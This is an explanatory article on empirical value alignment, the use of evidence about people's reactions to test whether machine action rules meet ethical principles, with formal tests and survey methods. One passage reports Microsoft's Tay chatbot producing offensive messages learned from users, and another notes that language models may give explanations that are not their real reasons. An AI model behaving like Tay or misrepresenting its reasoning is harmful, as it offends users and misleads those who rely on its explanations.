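# Empirical value alignment: how evidence about social responses informs the ethical evaluation of machine behaviour

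## What empirical value alignment is

Empirical value alignment is the gathering of facts about what people value, believe and do, for use in judging whether a machine's behaviour is ethical. For example, the designer of an automated ambulance has to decide when it may use its siren and lights. One simple rule would be to use them on every trip, since they get the vehicle there sooner. Ethically, a reason that is good enough for one ambulance is good enough for all of them, so the designer has to ask whether the reason would still hold if they all acted on it. That depends on whether other drivers would still pull over if ambulances ran their sirens on routine trips as well as emergencies. Moral philosophy cannot settle that question, which requires evidence about how drivers respond.

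The example and the name come from Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University and Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania, who developed the idea over three papers. In AI research, "value alignment" means getting machines to act in keeping with human values. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) divides it into two kinds. "Mimetic" alignment imitates human preferences, survey answers or behaviour, while "anchored" alignment ties the machine to things worth valuing for their own sake, such as honesty or health. The paper proposes a hybrid in which imitation supplies only beliefs about the world.

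A year later, in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) called that supporting job "empirical VA". In their account, ethics derives the conditions an action must meet to be right, and empirical VA finds out whether the world meets them. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) called these conditions test propositions, meaning statements, derived from an ethical principle, that must be true for the machine's rule of action to be ethical. They write that in this version learning from people "does none of the normative work", where "normative" refers to claims about what ought to be done rather than descriptions of what is the case.

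### Two senses of "value"

The scheme depends on an ambiguity in the word "value". Kim and his co-authors start from a 2015 statement of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, who described two ways to align a machine: it could infer people's preferences by observing them, or it could imitate the way humans acquire ethical values. Kim and colleagues think these are different goals, though Russell and his co-authors presented them as two ways to reach the same one. "Value" can mean something that people see as desirable, which a researcher can learn about by observing and asking them. It can also mean an ethical principle that somebody can defend with reasons but cannot establish by observation.

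Researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that authors used values, goals and preferences interchangeably as the thing to align a machine with. This matters in practice because the standard method of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on preferences. People rank a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that ranks highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to the economic theory of revealed preference and lists its assumptions, the first being that preferences adequately represent human values. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, finds that most AI systems deployed at scale rest on the same assumption, whether stated or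 not.

Some philosophers doubt that machine designers are entitled to use the other sense of the word. LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical, partly because such benchmarks assume without argument that moral questions have objective answers. They prefer to talk about values, which always belong to someone, and to ask openly whose values they are. Someone who takes this view could still use the ambulance test. The finding about drivers would still be true, but the verdict would hold only for people who accept the principle behind it.

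### The is-ought gap

Observation cannot establish an ethical principle. The usual explanation is the is-ought gap, David Hume's thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from purely factual premises. Kim and his co-authors often call an attempt to cross this gap the "naturalistic fallacy", after a phrase of the philosopher G. E. Moore. Their example is the inference that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The premise only describes how people behave, so it cannot establish a conclusion about right and wrong, even one we accept.

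Singer (2015) states the thesis exactly in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." The word "relevantly" is needed because Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that the simplest version of the thesis fails. For example, "few people tell the truth" validly implies that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. The conclusion contains a moral phrase, but the premise gives that phrase no support. According to Magnus and Mandle, in *What kind of is-ought gap...?*, Singer answers that the conclusions in such cases make no substantive claim about what anyone ought to do.

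Singer's thesis is about valid arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Scientists and machine-learning systems mostly reason more loosely, from samples to generalisations. Magnus and Mandle hold that there need not be a gap between "is" and "ought" for this looser kind of inference, depending on how one spells out good inferential practice. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* argues that non-moral beliefs might be enough to justify moral ones even if nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". If either objection is right, the logical gap alone does not show that a machine could never learn morals from data. Kim and his co-authors need further support, which they draw from what data about people actually contain.

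An engineer could make the inference from data to conduct valid by adding the missing premise, "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values". Kim and colleagues reply that this premise is unacceptable on its face, because behavioural research has found that most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. In the 2018 paper they add that the premise defeats itself, because people do not themselves want to have the values they observe in others. By 2021 they also objected that the premise raises the original question again, because the engineer must still say which facts show that machines ought to imitate us.

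The premise still fails if trainers remove bad behaviour from the data, because they must use some standard to decide what is bad, and the machine then reflects that standard. Kim and his co-authors do not object to this procedure, as long as the trainers state and defend their principles.

A subtler repair is to assume an ethical framework and use data only to estimate its numbers. For instance, one might assume that human values take the form of a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and estimate the scores from people's choices. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it", since choosing a framework is itself a normative commitment. People's choices are also hard to interpret. A person who picks one answer over another may be acting on a deep conviction or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the options,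 and an observer cannot tell which by collecting more records of the same kind.

Part of this objection also applies to Kim, Hooker and Donaldson. They assume a framework, and they say in their 2021 paper that they are not trying to defend the particular principles they chose. But they can claim that they state their normative premises openly, so critics can challenge them, and that they never use data about people to support those premises.

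### Evidence put to the wrong use

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the crudest example Kim and colleagues give. It learned to converse from what Twitter users wrote to it. Microsoft launched Tay on a Wednesday in March and apologised two days later (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how the bot had gone within hours from parroting users to producing offensive messages of its own. Tay had no standard for rejecting anything users taught it, and Kim and colleagues call its alignment purely imitative.

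Tay is weaker evidence for their thesis than it looks. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot. If that is so, Tay's input was a bad sample of what people value, which is an ordinary empirical mistake with standard remedies. A Tay trained on a representative sample would presumably have been more polite, but it would still have had no way to tell whether the representative view was right.

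The robotic wheelchair is more interesting because it worked. Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, had their wheelchair record where pedestrians walked in campus buildings at the University of Michigan. They put each position on a scale from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall, counted how often people occupied each part of it, and weighted the route planner towards the parts people used more. They then drove the wheelchair for about 90 minutes each with and without the learned norm. With the norm, its average position in corridors moved right, from 0.48 to 0.66. It passed oncoming pedestrians on the left, as Americans expect, in 88.5% of 61 encounters, against 59.5% of 42 without the norm. Pedestrians also shifted by some 15 to 20 centimetres, so the wheelchair strengthened the habit it had learned from them.

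The gap appears when the wheelchair detects a bias in how people walk and, in the words of Johnson and Kuipers, "interprets this bias as a social norm that it should follow". The "should" does not come from the position counts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could produce a "demon wheelchair" on a jostling New York street. They attribute the good result to the choice of training site, which they treat as ethics applied to the data. That may give Johnson and Kuipers too much credit, since they describe the site simply as campus buildings that the wheelchair explored.

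The New York case is also only a thought experiment, and the real wheelchair had some protection against that outcome. A separate part of the planner handled collision risk, and the average passing distance hardly changed when the researchers added the learned norm (0.50 metres without it, 0.52 with it). The designers' own rule about collisions kept people safe. The pedestrian data showed only which side people keep to in Michigan. A designer who already believes that a wheelchair should not startle or obstruct people needs to know this, and would need a different answer in Japan.

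In the third system, experts supply the data. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a program that works out ethical principles from cases that ethicists enter. One set of cases concerns when a car should take control from its driver. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, scores each possible action on them, and says which action is preferable. For example, the car should take over if the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, but not if the driver changes lanes to get round an object.

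The program begins by treating all actions as equally preferable, then tightens its rule until it agrees with every verdict. After those two cases, the rule prefers an action that is at least one point better at keeping the car in lane, or one that is at most one point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy. Further cases, such as a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger, test the rule, and the program adds clauses when necessary. Unlike Tay or the wheelchair, the program produces a principle that anyone can read and trace back to the cases behind it.

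This approach gives no reason to think the verdicts are correct. Kim and colleagues consider two defences. The first is that ethicists' intuitions tend to match valid principles. But nobody could check this without already knowing the valid principles, which would make the intuitions unnecessary. Studies also find that professional ethicists are about as prone to irrelevant influences as everyone else. The second defence follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that thoughtful people perceive right and wrong much as they perceive logical truths. This avoids that problem, but it relies on a contested theory that offers little help when thoughtful people disagree.

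Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, and the program shows exactly where a disagreement lies. This restriction is sensible and deals with conflict among the experts, but it does not address errors they share.

### Narrow and wider uses, top-down and bottom-up

In all three systems, people's words, movements or verdicts supplied the standard of conduct. This is the wide use of human data, in which a machine learns its values from people. In the narrow use, applying an ethical principle depends on a factual question, and the data are used only to answer that question. Empirical value alignment, as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson define its role, is the narrow use. The same observation can be used either way. A survey showing that drivers would ignore overused sirens counts against the ambulance's rule because an ethical principle makes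 their reaction relevant. Programming the ambulance with whatever siren policy drivers liked best would be the wide use.

An older classification does not match this distinction. In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach divided machine ethics into top-down approaches, which install ethical principles in the machine directly, bottom-up approaches, in which the machine learns from experience, and hybrids of the two. The wider use of human data is roughly the bottom-up approach. The narrow use has no obvious place in the classification because, as Kim and colleagues point out, Allen, Smit and Wallach were writing about how to teach a machine, whereas Kim and colleagues ask what justifies the result. A trainer who rewards a robot for conduct the trainer already believes is right is teaching bottom-up, as parents do, but the justification comes from the trainer's principles. An engineer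 could also install rules top-down that were copied from an opinion poll and justified only by facts about opinion.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson call their scheme a hybrid, although data contribute none of its norms. The label can confuse readers, because in most hybrids the data contribute some of the norms. For example, *HAVA* (2025), a method for agents that learn by reward, combines written rules with norms learned from data, on the grounds that designers cannot write out every rule or verify that a learning system has picked up every important norm.

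Recent surveys mostly keep the old vocabulary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses the same three headings and classes Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million human annotations about everyday morality, as bottom-up. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the point that top-down theories give clear guidance but oversimplify hard cases, while bottom-up methods are flexible but may be inconsistent. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports a criticism closer to that of Kim and his co-authors, that bottom-up models lack a transparent justification and that hybrids without an explicit ethical theory inherit this problem.

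Other reviews divide the subject by task. McKinlay and colleagues separate the normative problem of deciding which values a system should follow from the technical problem of getting it to follow them. They found that work on the normative problem is comparatively rare, mostly conceptual, and seldom developed into a usable procedure. Empirical value alignment would belong to this small body of work, as an attempt at such a procedure. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise separates learning social norms from following ethical principles, and criticises several methods for the second task because they never make clear where their moral values come from.

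Few authors besides the three who coined it use the name "empirical value alignment". Many more do the work it describes, often without an ethical test in mind. For example, psychologists poll the public about driverless cars, as in the Moral Machine project, and roboticists measure how pedestrians react to a robot. Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* uses the similar term "empirical AI alignment research" differently, to mean experiments on AI systems themselves, such as tests of whether a training method makes a language model behave as its designers intend.

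Dung also observes that many findings in that field are "mixed" claims, which are factual in form but contain a term, such as "harmless", that presupposes a value judgement. The same applies to evidence about people. A researcher measuring which of two siren policies does less harm must first decide what counts as harm, so the factual half of the method is less free of ethics than the division of labour suggests.

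In empirical value alignment, the designer first writes down the machine's action plan, a rule of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and uses an ethical principle to derive a test proposition that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Researchers then identify the stakeholders, meaning anyone whom the machine affects or whose reactions change its effects, whether or not they use it. They ask these people what they think and what they would do, and where possible they also observe what people actually do. Since the test often concerns conditions that do not yet exist, such as every ambulance using its siren on every trip, the researchers have to estimate how people would behave under those conditions. The designer then checks the test proposition against the findings. If they show it to be false, the plan is unethical. If it holds up, the plan must still be tested against the other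 principles, and Kim and colleagues allow that a plan that passes all their tests may still not be ethical.

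## Turning an ethical principle into a factual question

Kim and colleagues apply their ethical tests to an action together with the agent's reasons for it. They take this approach from deontology, a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant that looks for duties in the logic of an agent's reasoning. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, give the example of a hiccup, which has a cause but is not an action because nobody chooses it for a reason. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action, even if the reasons for it are poor, as long as they are coherent enough to explain the choice.

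### Action plans and operators

An action plan puts the reasons and the action into a conditional:

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

Here a is the agent, C(a) is the list of reasons and A(a) is the action. The arrow means that the agent takes the reasons as justifying the action, not that they logically entail it, since wanting a watch does not entail stealing one. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, explain that the list must be complete, meaning that the agent acts whenever all the reasons hold and might not act if any were missing. When a machine acts, they say the agent is the human programmer, and the question is whether the programmer can ethically put this rule into the machine.

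All the tests are based on the idea behind the ambulance example, that a reason good enough for one agent is good enough for every agent it applies to. Kim and his co-authors call this idea the universality of reason.

The tests use two operators. ◇ₐS means that agent a can rationally believe S, and P(S) means that S is physically possible. A related symbol, □ₐS, means that rationality requires a to believe S. Agent a can rationally believe S exactly when rationality does not require a to deny S. Kim and colleagues borrow only the notation from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. They give no rules of proof and no formal account of when a statement containing the operators is true.

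### Generalization: the theft and the siren

An action plan passes the generalization test if the agent can rationally believe that everyone could have the same plan while the agent's own reasons still hold and the agent still acts. In symbols, with ∀x for "every agent x" and ∧ for "and":

◇ₐP( ∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Suppose someone sees wristwatches on open display in a shop and steals one. The thief has two reasons: C₁, "I would like an item on display", and C₂, "I can get away with stealing it". The action, A₁, is stealing the item. The plan speaks of an item because the thief would reason the same way about a pen. Putting the plan into the formula produces the test proposition:

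◇ₐP( ∀x(C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

For this to be true, the thief must be able to believe that everyone could steal on these terms while the thief still wanted the item, could still get away with it, and took it. But if everyone stole whenever they could, shops would install security measures and the thief would no longer get away with it, so C₂ would fail. The proposition is therefore false and the plan is unethical.

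The test is whether a thief's reasons for stealing are consistent with everyone else acting on them. The answer depends on how shop owners would react to widespread theft, so Kim and colleagues suggest asking them. The owners' moral opinion of thieves and the money they lose are irrelevant, and the test does not depend on one theft leading to others.

The ambulance's action, A₂, is to use its siren and lights, and its only reason, C₃, is that doing so can get it to its destination sooner. The test proposition is that the designer can rationally believe that sirens could still save time if every ambulance used them on every trip. This depends on how other drivers would respond. If most of them would ignore sirens that sounded all day, the proposition is false.

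### Utility: pulling into traffic

Utilitarians usually judge an act by its consequences. Kim and colleagues turn this into a requirement on reasoning, so that an agent who makes a reasonable mistake about consequences has not acted wrongly. The agent must be able to rationally believe that the action creates at least as much total expected utility, over everyone affected, as any ethical alternative. In symbols:

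◇ₐ∀B( E(C(a), B(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), B(a)) )

B stands for any alternative action, u measures total net expected utility, and E means that the alternative is available in the circumstances and passes the other two tests. This restriction stops a large benefit from outweighing a wrong. Hooker and Kim describe a company that testifies falsely against an innocent manager, sending her to prison, to satisfy the media and raise its share price. Simply adding up the benefits might favour this if there were enough shareholders. The restricted principle rules the plan out because it violates the manager's autonomy.

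In the example, a car is waiting to enter a main road. Its driver, or the designer of its software, wants to join the traffic (C₄) and can do so without waiting for a gap (C₅). The action, A₃, is to pull straight in, and the alternative, A₄, is to wait. In some parts of the world, drivers consider pulling straight in wrong and do not expect it, so it could cause an accident. There, u is lower for A₃ than for A₄, and the plan fails. Elsewhere, drivers expect the manoeuvre and make allowances for it, so the same plan might pass under the same principle.

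Kim and colleagues say that designers can infer the answer from popular views about acceptable driving. This is a shortcut, because the risk of a crash depends on what drivers expect and how they respond, whether or not they approve. In a city where people often pull in, drivers may tell a pollster that it is unacceptable and still brake for those who do it. A survey for this purpose should ask drivers what they expect as well as what they approve of.

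### Autonomy: the pedestrian and the brake

The third principle forbids an agent to adopt a plan that the agent must believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other has given informed consent. Two plans are consistent if the agent can rationally believe either that both actions could happen together or that the two sets of reasons could not both apply. With C′(b) and A′(b) for the other agent's reasons and action, ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

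◇ₐP( A(a) ∧ A′(b) ) ∨ ¬□ₐP( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )

The part after "or" allows some kinds of coercion. Suppose a pedestrian decides to cross a road if no cars are coming, misses one, and starts across. A bystander sees the car and pulls the pedestrian back. Their actions conflict, but their plans don't, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if no car was coming and the bystander planned to intervene only if one was. The bystander has therefore respected the pedestrian's autonomy.

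Autonomy in this sense protects a person's plans but not their wishes. Hooker and Kim discuss a care system that must decide whether to tell a supervisor that a patient has refused medication. Anderson and Anderson, whose program learns principles from ethicists' verdicts, treated telling the supervisor as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree because the patient may dislike being reported, but reporting does not prevent anything the patient plans to do. Reporting would violate autonomy if it led to the loss of privileges the patient planned to use, unless the patient had knowingly agreed to that arrangement beforehand. Settling the question therefore requires evidence about what patients plan and what they have consented to, rather than a survey of how they feel about being reported.

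In the driving example, a pedestrian, b, dashes in front of driver a's fast-moving car while another driver, c, follows closely behind. Driver a can brake hard or not, and Kim and colleagues test each plan in turn. Braking might conflict with c's plans, whatever they are, because a rear-end crash could injure c. But driver a can rationally believe that braking without a crash is possible, "even if this is improbable", so braking passes. Not braking would kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, and driver a cannot rationally believe that this is consistent with the pedestrian's plans. Driver a also has no reason to think that the circumstances behind the two plans could never occur together, so not braking fails. Since only braking is left, the other tests are unnecessary.

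This case shows a limit to using evidence about people. In their 2019 version, Kim and colleagues say that "the physics of the situation decides" both test propositions, and that there is little point in sampling how drivers behave in such situations or what they think about braking. Even if most people polled favoured protecting the car behind, the verdict would not change.

| Action plan | Test | Deciding fact | Whose reaction supplies it | Result |
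|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal from an open display | Generalization | Whether theft would still succeed if everyone stole on these terms | Shop owners | Fails |
| Use the siren whenever it saves time | Generalization | Whether sirens would still save time on every trip | Other drivers | Fails if most would ignore them |
| Pull into traffic without waiting for a gap | Utility | Whether drivers on the main road expect it and make room | Other drivers | Fails where they do not |
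| Brake for the pedestrian | Autonomy | Whether the car could stop without injuring the driver behind | Nobody | Passes |
| Do not brake | Autonomy | Whether the pedestrian could escape serious injury | Nobody | Fails |

### How much "physically possible" demands

Taken literally, the operator P sets a very weak condition. It is physically possible for everyone to steal whenever they can while shops buy no cameras and go on leaving watches on open trays, and a rational person can believe that this is possible. The theft therefore passes, and so does the siren, because drivers could keep pulling over forever. Surveying shop owners would also be pointless, since a survey shows what people would probably do and the formula concerns only what could happen.

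Kim and colleagues evidently mean something stronger. When they explain the theft in words, they say the thief cannot rationally believe that the theft *would* succeed if everyone stole. That is a prediction, and surveys can provide evidence about it. If P meant "this is what would happen", the theft and the siren would get the verdicts they intend.

The braking case, however, depends on the weak reading. Suppose the car behind is so close that a crash is nearly certain. Braking still passes the autonomy test if a harmless stop only has to be possible. If the designer has to predict what would happen, the test forbids both choices, because braking would injure c and not braking would injure the pedestrian. The claim that nobody's reaction matters would also be false, because c's injuries depend partly on how quickly c brakes, and researchers can measure drivers' reaction times.

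The weak reading also has an odd consequence. The utility test compares only options that pass the other tests, so it cannot favour not braking, however many people a crash would hurt. Kim and his co-authors specify that the car behind has one occupant, but by their reasoning the answer would be the same if it were a full bus.

The 2019 version suggests a way to separate the cases. Kim and colleagues point out that braking "does not necessarily cause an accident", whereas failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. So perhaps a plan violates autonomy only when harm is nearly certain. That test needs a threshold, and neither version gives one. Researchers also need a threshold for the siren, to know whether the plan fails when a third of drivers stop yielding or only when nearly all do.

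Other formal versions of Kant's universal-law test include the expected reaction as a premise instead. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built one in Isabelle, a program that checks logical proofs and helps construct them. In this version, a plan is wrong if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted it. Singh adds the premise that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. The program then proves that lying is wrong when the liar's goal requires someone to believe the lie. Joking passes the test because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it. Isabelle can list the facts used in each proof, so a critic can see which premise to challenge.

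Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, takes a similar approach to a false promise to repay a friend. One premise is that people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. As Olson acknowledges, this is too strict, because promising survives occasional breaches. A better version would need terms such as "few" and "most". The threshold is again missing, though here the gap is easy to see.

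Neither Singh nor Olson collects evidence for these premises. Singh calls the necessary facts few and relatively uncontroversial, which is reasonable for the claim that habitual liars lose people's trust. It is less obvious how drivers would respond to constant sirens, so that question needs the evidence-gathering Kim and his co-authors ask for.

### How the reasons are described

An agent can also try to pass the generalization test by describing a plan very narrowly. In an example Singh uses, a man decides to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. Few people have that name, so trust would survive even if all of them lied.

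Hooker and Kim answer this objection by requiring a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasons. In their example, an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with the boss uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. A plan that includes the boss and the traffic as conditions passes, because those circumstances are rare and the authorities would never notice. But if the driver would also use the siren when late to collect children from day care, the boss was never part of the reason. The real plan is to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time and the driver can get away with it. That plan fails, because the city would crack down if every ambulance driver did it. In formal terms, if C ⇒ A is the agent's plan and C′ is a narrower condition that implies C, then C′ ⇒ A is not a plan.

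Software can have the same problem. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each time of day, such as using the siren for a non-emergency trip from X to Y between 9 and 10 in the morning. Each instruction applies so rarely that it passes the test by itself. Together they amount to using the siren whenever it saves time, so the designer has to test that overall plan.

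This answer helps because it replaces an argument about wording with another factual question about what the agent would do if one detail changed. For software, a tester can often find out by running the changed case. The answer does not help when the narrow reason is sincere. If a designer really would use the siren on routine trips only for one hospital's dialysis patients, the plan is already as general as the reasons behind it, and it might pass. Hooker and Kim also concede that humans still have to identify the plans.

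Whether a lie told to protect someone passes the test can depend on the reason for telling it. Hooker and Kim discuss the office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was. They say the workers lied to avoid tipping off the police. The lie would still achieve this if everyone in that position lied, even if the police believed none of them, so the plan passes. If the workers had instead lied to convince the police that the family was elsewhere, the plan would fail, just as lying for convenience does.

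Singh also concludes that it is permissible to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim, but for a different reason. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Singh reasons that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the plan is really to lie to a liar. The two approaches describe the plan differently, which raises the suspicion that people choose the description that gives the answer they already think is right.

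Olson avoids one problem by limiting the plan to an action and a purpose, with no circumstances. That rules out the John Doe trick. It also means that a designer has to put a condition such as "in an emergency" into the purpose. The action still needs a description, and Olson admits that a murder described as destroying a collection of cells might pass. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. Singh also treats translating real situations into plans as an open problem.

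The same issue underlies an objection to the autonomy test. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, imagines two guests at a party who both want the last slice of brie. One gets there first and eats it. Neither has done anything wrong, yet their plans conflict, so McDonald concludes that the principle is too strict. The bus-stop example suggests a reply. If each guest plans to take the slice only on reaching it first, the plans are consistent, because only one guest can be first. The plans conflict if each guest simply plans to take the slice, and the formula does not determine which description is correct.

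### Principles taken as given

Kim and colleagues sketch arguments for their principles and refer readers to other work for the full case. For autonomy, they argue that someone who violates another person's autonomy for certain reasons must accept that the other person could have the same reasons to do it back. The violator therefore endorses interference with their own plans, which is a contradiction. For utility, they argue that anyone who regards happiness as valuable in itself must regard everyone's happiness that way. They say that they only want to show how principles and evidence can fit together.

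That is a fair defence of the general method, which could work with other principles. But the choice of principle affects what researchers need to find out. In a footnote, Kim and his co-authors allow that it might be more rational to do the best for whoever is worst off, as John Rawls proposed, than to maximise the total. Researchers studying the car that pulls into traffic would then have to find out both how large the risk of a crash is and who bears it.

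The principles also depend on each other. The utility test considers only alternatives that respect autonomy, but autonomy protects only ethical plans, and a plan that fails the utility test is not ethical. Kim and his co-authors say that the definition applies "recursively", but they do not explain where a designer should start.

McDonald argues that the three tests together are still too permissive. In one case, buyers of a driverless car agree that it will stay locked unless they are doing whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. In another, everyone agrees in advance that a car facing an unavoidable crash may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people inside. McDonald thinks both arrangements pass, because everyone has consented, everyone could adopt them and they maximise utility, but that both are wrong because they treat people merely as means. Kim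 and his co-authors can reply that they never claimed their tests were sufficient, but then a designer whose plan passes every test still can't conclude that it is permissible.

McDonald also points out that the generalization test detects only plans that would defeat themselves. A plan never to help anyone would pass, because a society of egoists is possible, however unpleasant. Kant objected that nobody could rationally *will* to live in one. Olson captures this objection by adding the premises that a person must be alive to will anything and that everyone needs somebody's help to stay alive. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) had already suggested strengthening a consistency test on plans with "buttressing" rules.

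McDonald's own remedy is Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. McDonald doubts that a machine could apply this rule from descriptive facts, because deciding who counts as a person, and what counts as merely using one, takes ethical insight. If so, some principles will never yield a purely factual test proposition, and a method that requires one will tend to favour principles that do.

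McDonald also objects that machines would need an understanding of rational belief and justification that no AI system had in 2022. This objection is weaker because the scheme does not require machines to have that understanding. The designer can apply the tests, and Kim and colleagues say that the test propositions need not appear in the machine's rules.

### Written rules and trained networks

The tests apply only to rules with an "if" and a "then". Kim and colleagues accept that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions must therefore consist of explicit rules. Most current AI systems, including chatbots, are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and contain no explicit list of rules.

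In 2021 they replied that rule-based AI was regaining favour, especially among developers of driverless cars, and that engineers knew how to debug very large sets of rules. They added that developers can combine rules with machine learning, or derive rules that approximate a trained network's behaviour and test those rules. The second option is the most relevant to present systems, but the derived rules could match the network on ordinary trips and differ from it in the rare cases where ethics matters most.

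The plan could instead refer to the network itself. Hooker and Kim formulate a rule that an ambulance should use its siren and lights if a network with a certain architecture and training indicates that the patient should travel with them. To test this rule, a designer would have to ask what would happen if every ambulance used such a network to decide. That depends on how often the network's output is to use the siren, which nobody can tell from the rule.

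Reasons might also come from the network itself. Hooker (2018), in an earlier version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, suggested training a network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then applying the ethical tests to those reasons. Language models will now explain almost any answer on request, but the reason they give may not be the real one. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models to describe their ethical logic and to respond to moral dilemmas. The paper cautions that even stable answers show only how a model behaves under a particular prompt. Before testing a stated reason, a designer would need to vary the details of the case, as with the ambulance driver and the day care, and check that the model's behaviour follows the reason it gave.

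*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) comes closer to such a check. One of its measures is whether a model applies its principles consistently across contexts or shifts under situational pressure, which the paper links to the philosophical idea of universalizability. Consistency is useful evidence about what a model's real rule is, but it does not show that the rule would pass the generalization test. For example, an ambulance crew could consistently follow a rule of using the siren on every trip, and that rule would still fail the test.

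Developers also write down principles for language models, though often in a form that the tests cannot use. *SIGMA* (2026) concerns alignment from a written specification, under which the model should do "what a deeply and skillfully ethical person would do" in its position. That instruction has no condition to generalize. The specification also has a more specific rule against acquiring resources beyond what the current task needs, which a designer could easily turn into an action plan.

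*Ethics Testing* (2026) turns broad principles into criteria for testing a system. For "do no harm", the criteria are the types of harm in a published classification of harmful content, such as doxing (publishing someone's private details). This resembles the step from a principle to a test proposition, but the tester examines what the system produces and does not need to know why, so the method can work on a neural network. It would miss the problem in the ambulance example, though, because no single use of the siren does the damage.

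*Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) comes closest to an action plan, proposing explicit rules for what a language model should do when it is unsure. At medium uncertainty, the model gives a partial answer and refers the user to an authoritative source. At high uncertainty, it gives a direct warning. These rules have the right form, but applying the generalization test to the second would raise the question of whether users would still pay attention to warnings if every chatbot gave them this often.

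## Asking people how they judge machines and how they would react

Whether the ambulance's siren policy passes the generalization test depends on what drivers would do if they heard sirens all day. The cheapest way to find out is to ask them. Their answers are stated reactions: what people say they think or would do. Researchers often collect them with vignettes, short descriptions of a scenario with some details varied at random.

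### How a vignette experiment works

Suppose a researcher writes a vignette in which the respondent is driving and an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. The text says either that local ambulances use the siren only in emergencies or that they use it on every trip. It also describes the traffic as either light or heavy. That makes four versions. A computer gives each of 400 drivers one version at random, so that 100 people read each, and asks whether they would pull over. With invented numbers, the shares saying yes might be:

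| Siren policy | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies only | 95% | 85% |
| Every trip | 60% | 40% |

Random assignment spreads cautious and impatient drivers about evenly over the four versions, so a large difference in the answers must come from the text. In light traffic, the every-trip policy lowers the share who would pull over by 35 percentage points. In heavy traffic it lowers it by 45. The average effect of the policy is the mean of the two, a fall of 40 points. In general:

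average effect = Σₜ wₜ × [ share(every trip, t) − share(emergencies only, t) ]

Here t is the level of traffic and wₜ is its weight. With equal weights the result is −40 points, but if three quarters of trips are in heavy traffic it is −42.5. The result therefore depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the people.

The siren test depends on how many drivers would still pull over, which is 60% in light traffic and 40% in heavy traffic. The average effect is also not quite the right measure for this, because it shows how much the policy changes people's answers.

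Choice experiments use the same arithmetic. Respondents choose between two options that differ in several features at once, and researchers compare how often respondents choose options with and without each feature.

### Acceptable, expected or done

A survey about constant sirens could ask whether respondents find the policy acceptable, what they expect other drivers to do, or what they would do themselves. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. For example, someone who disapproves of constant sirens may still pull over.

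The generalization test depends on what people would do, and the utility test may depend on what they expect, as with the car that pulls into traffic. People's approval of a machine's behaviour does not decide any of the tests by itself, but it may help predict protests or refusals to buy, which have consequences.

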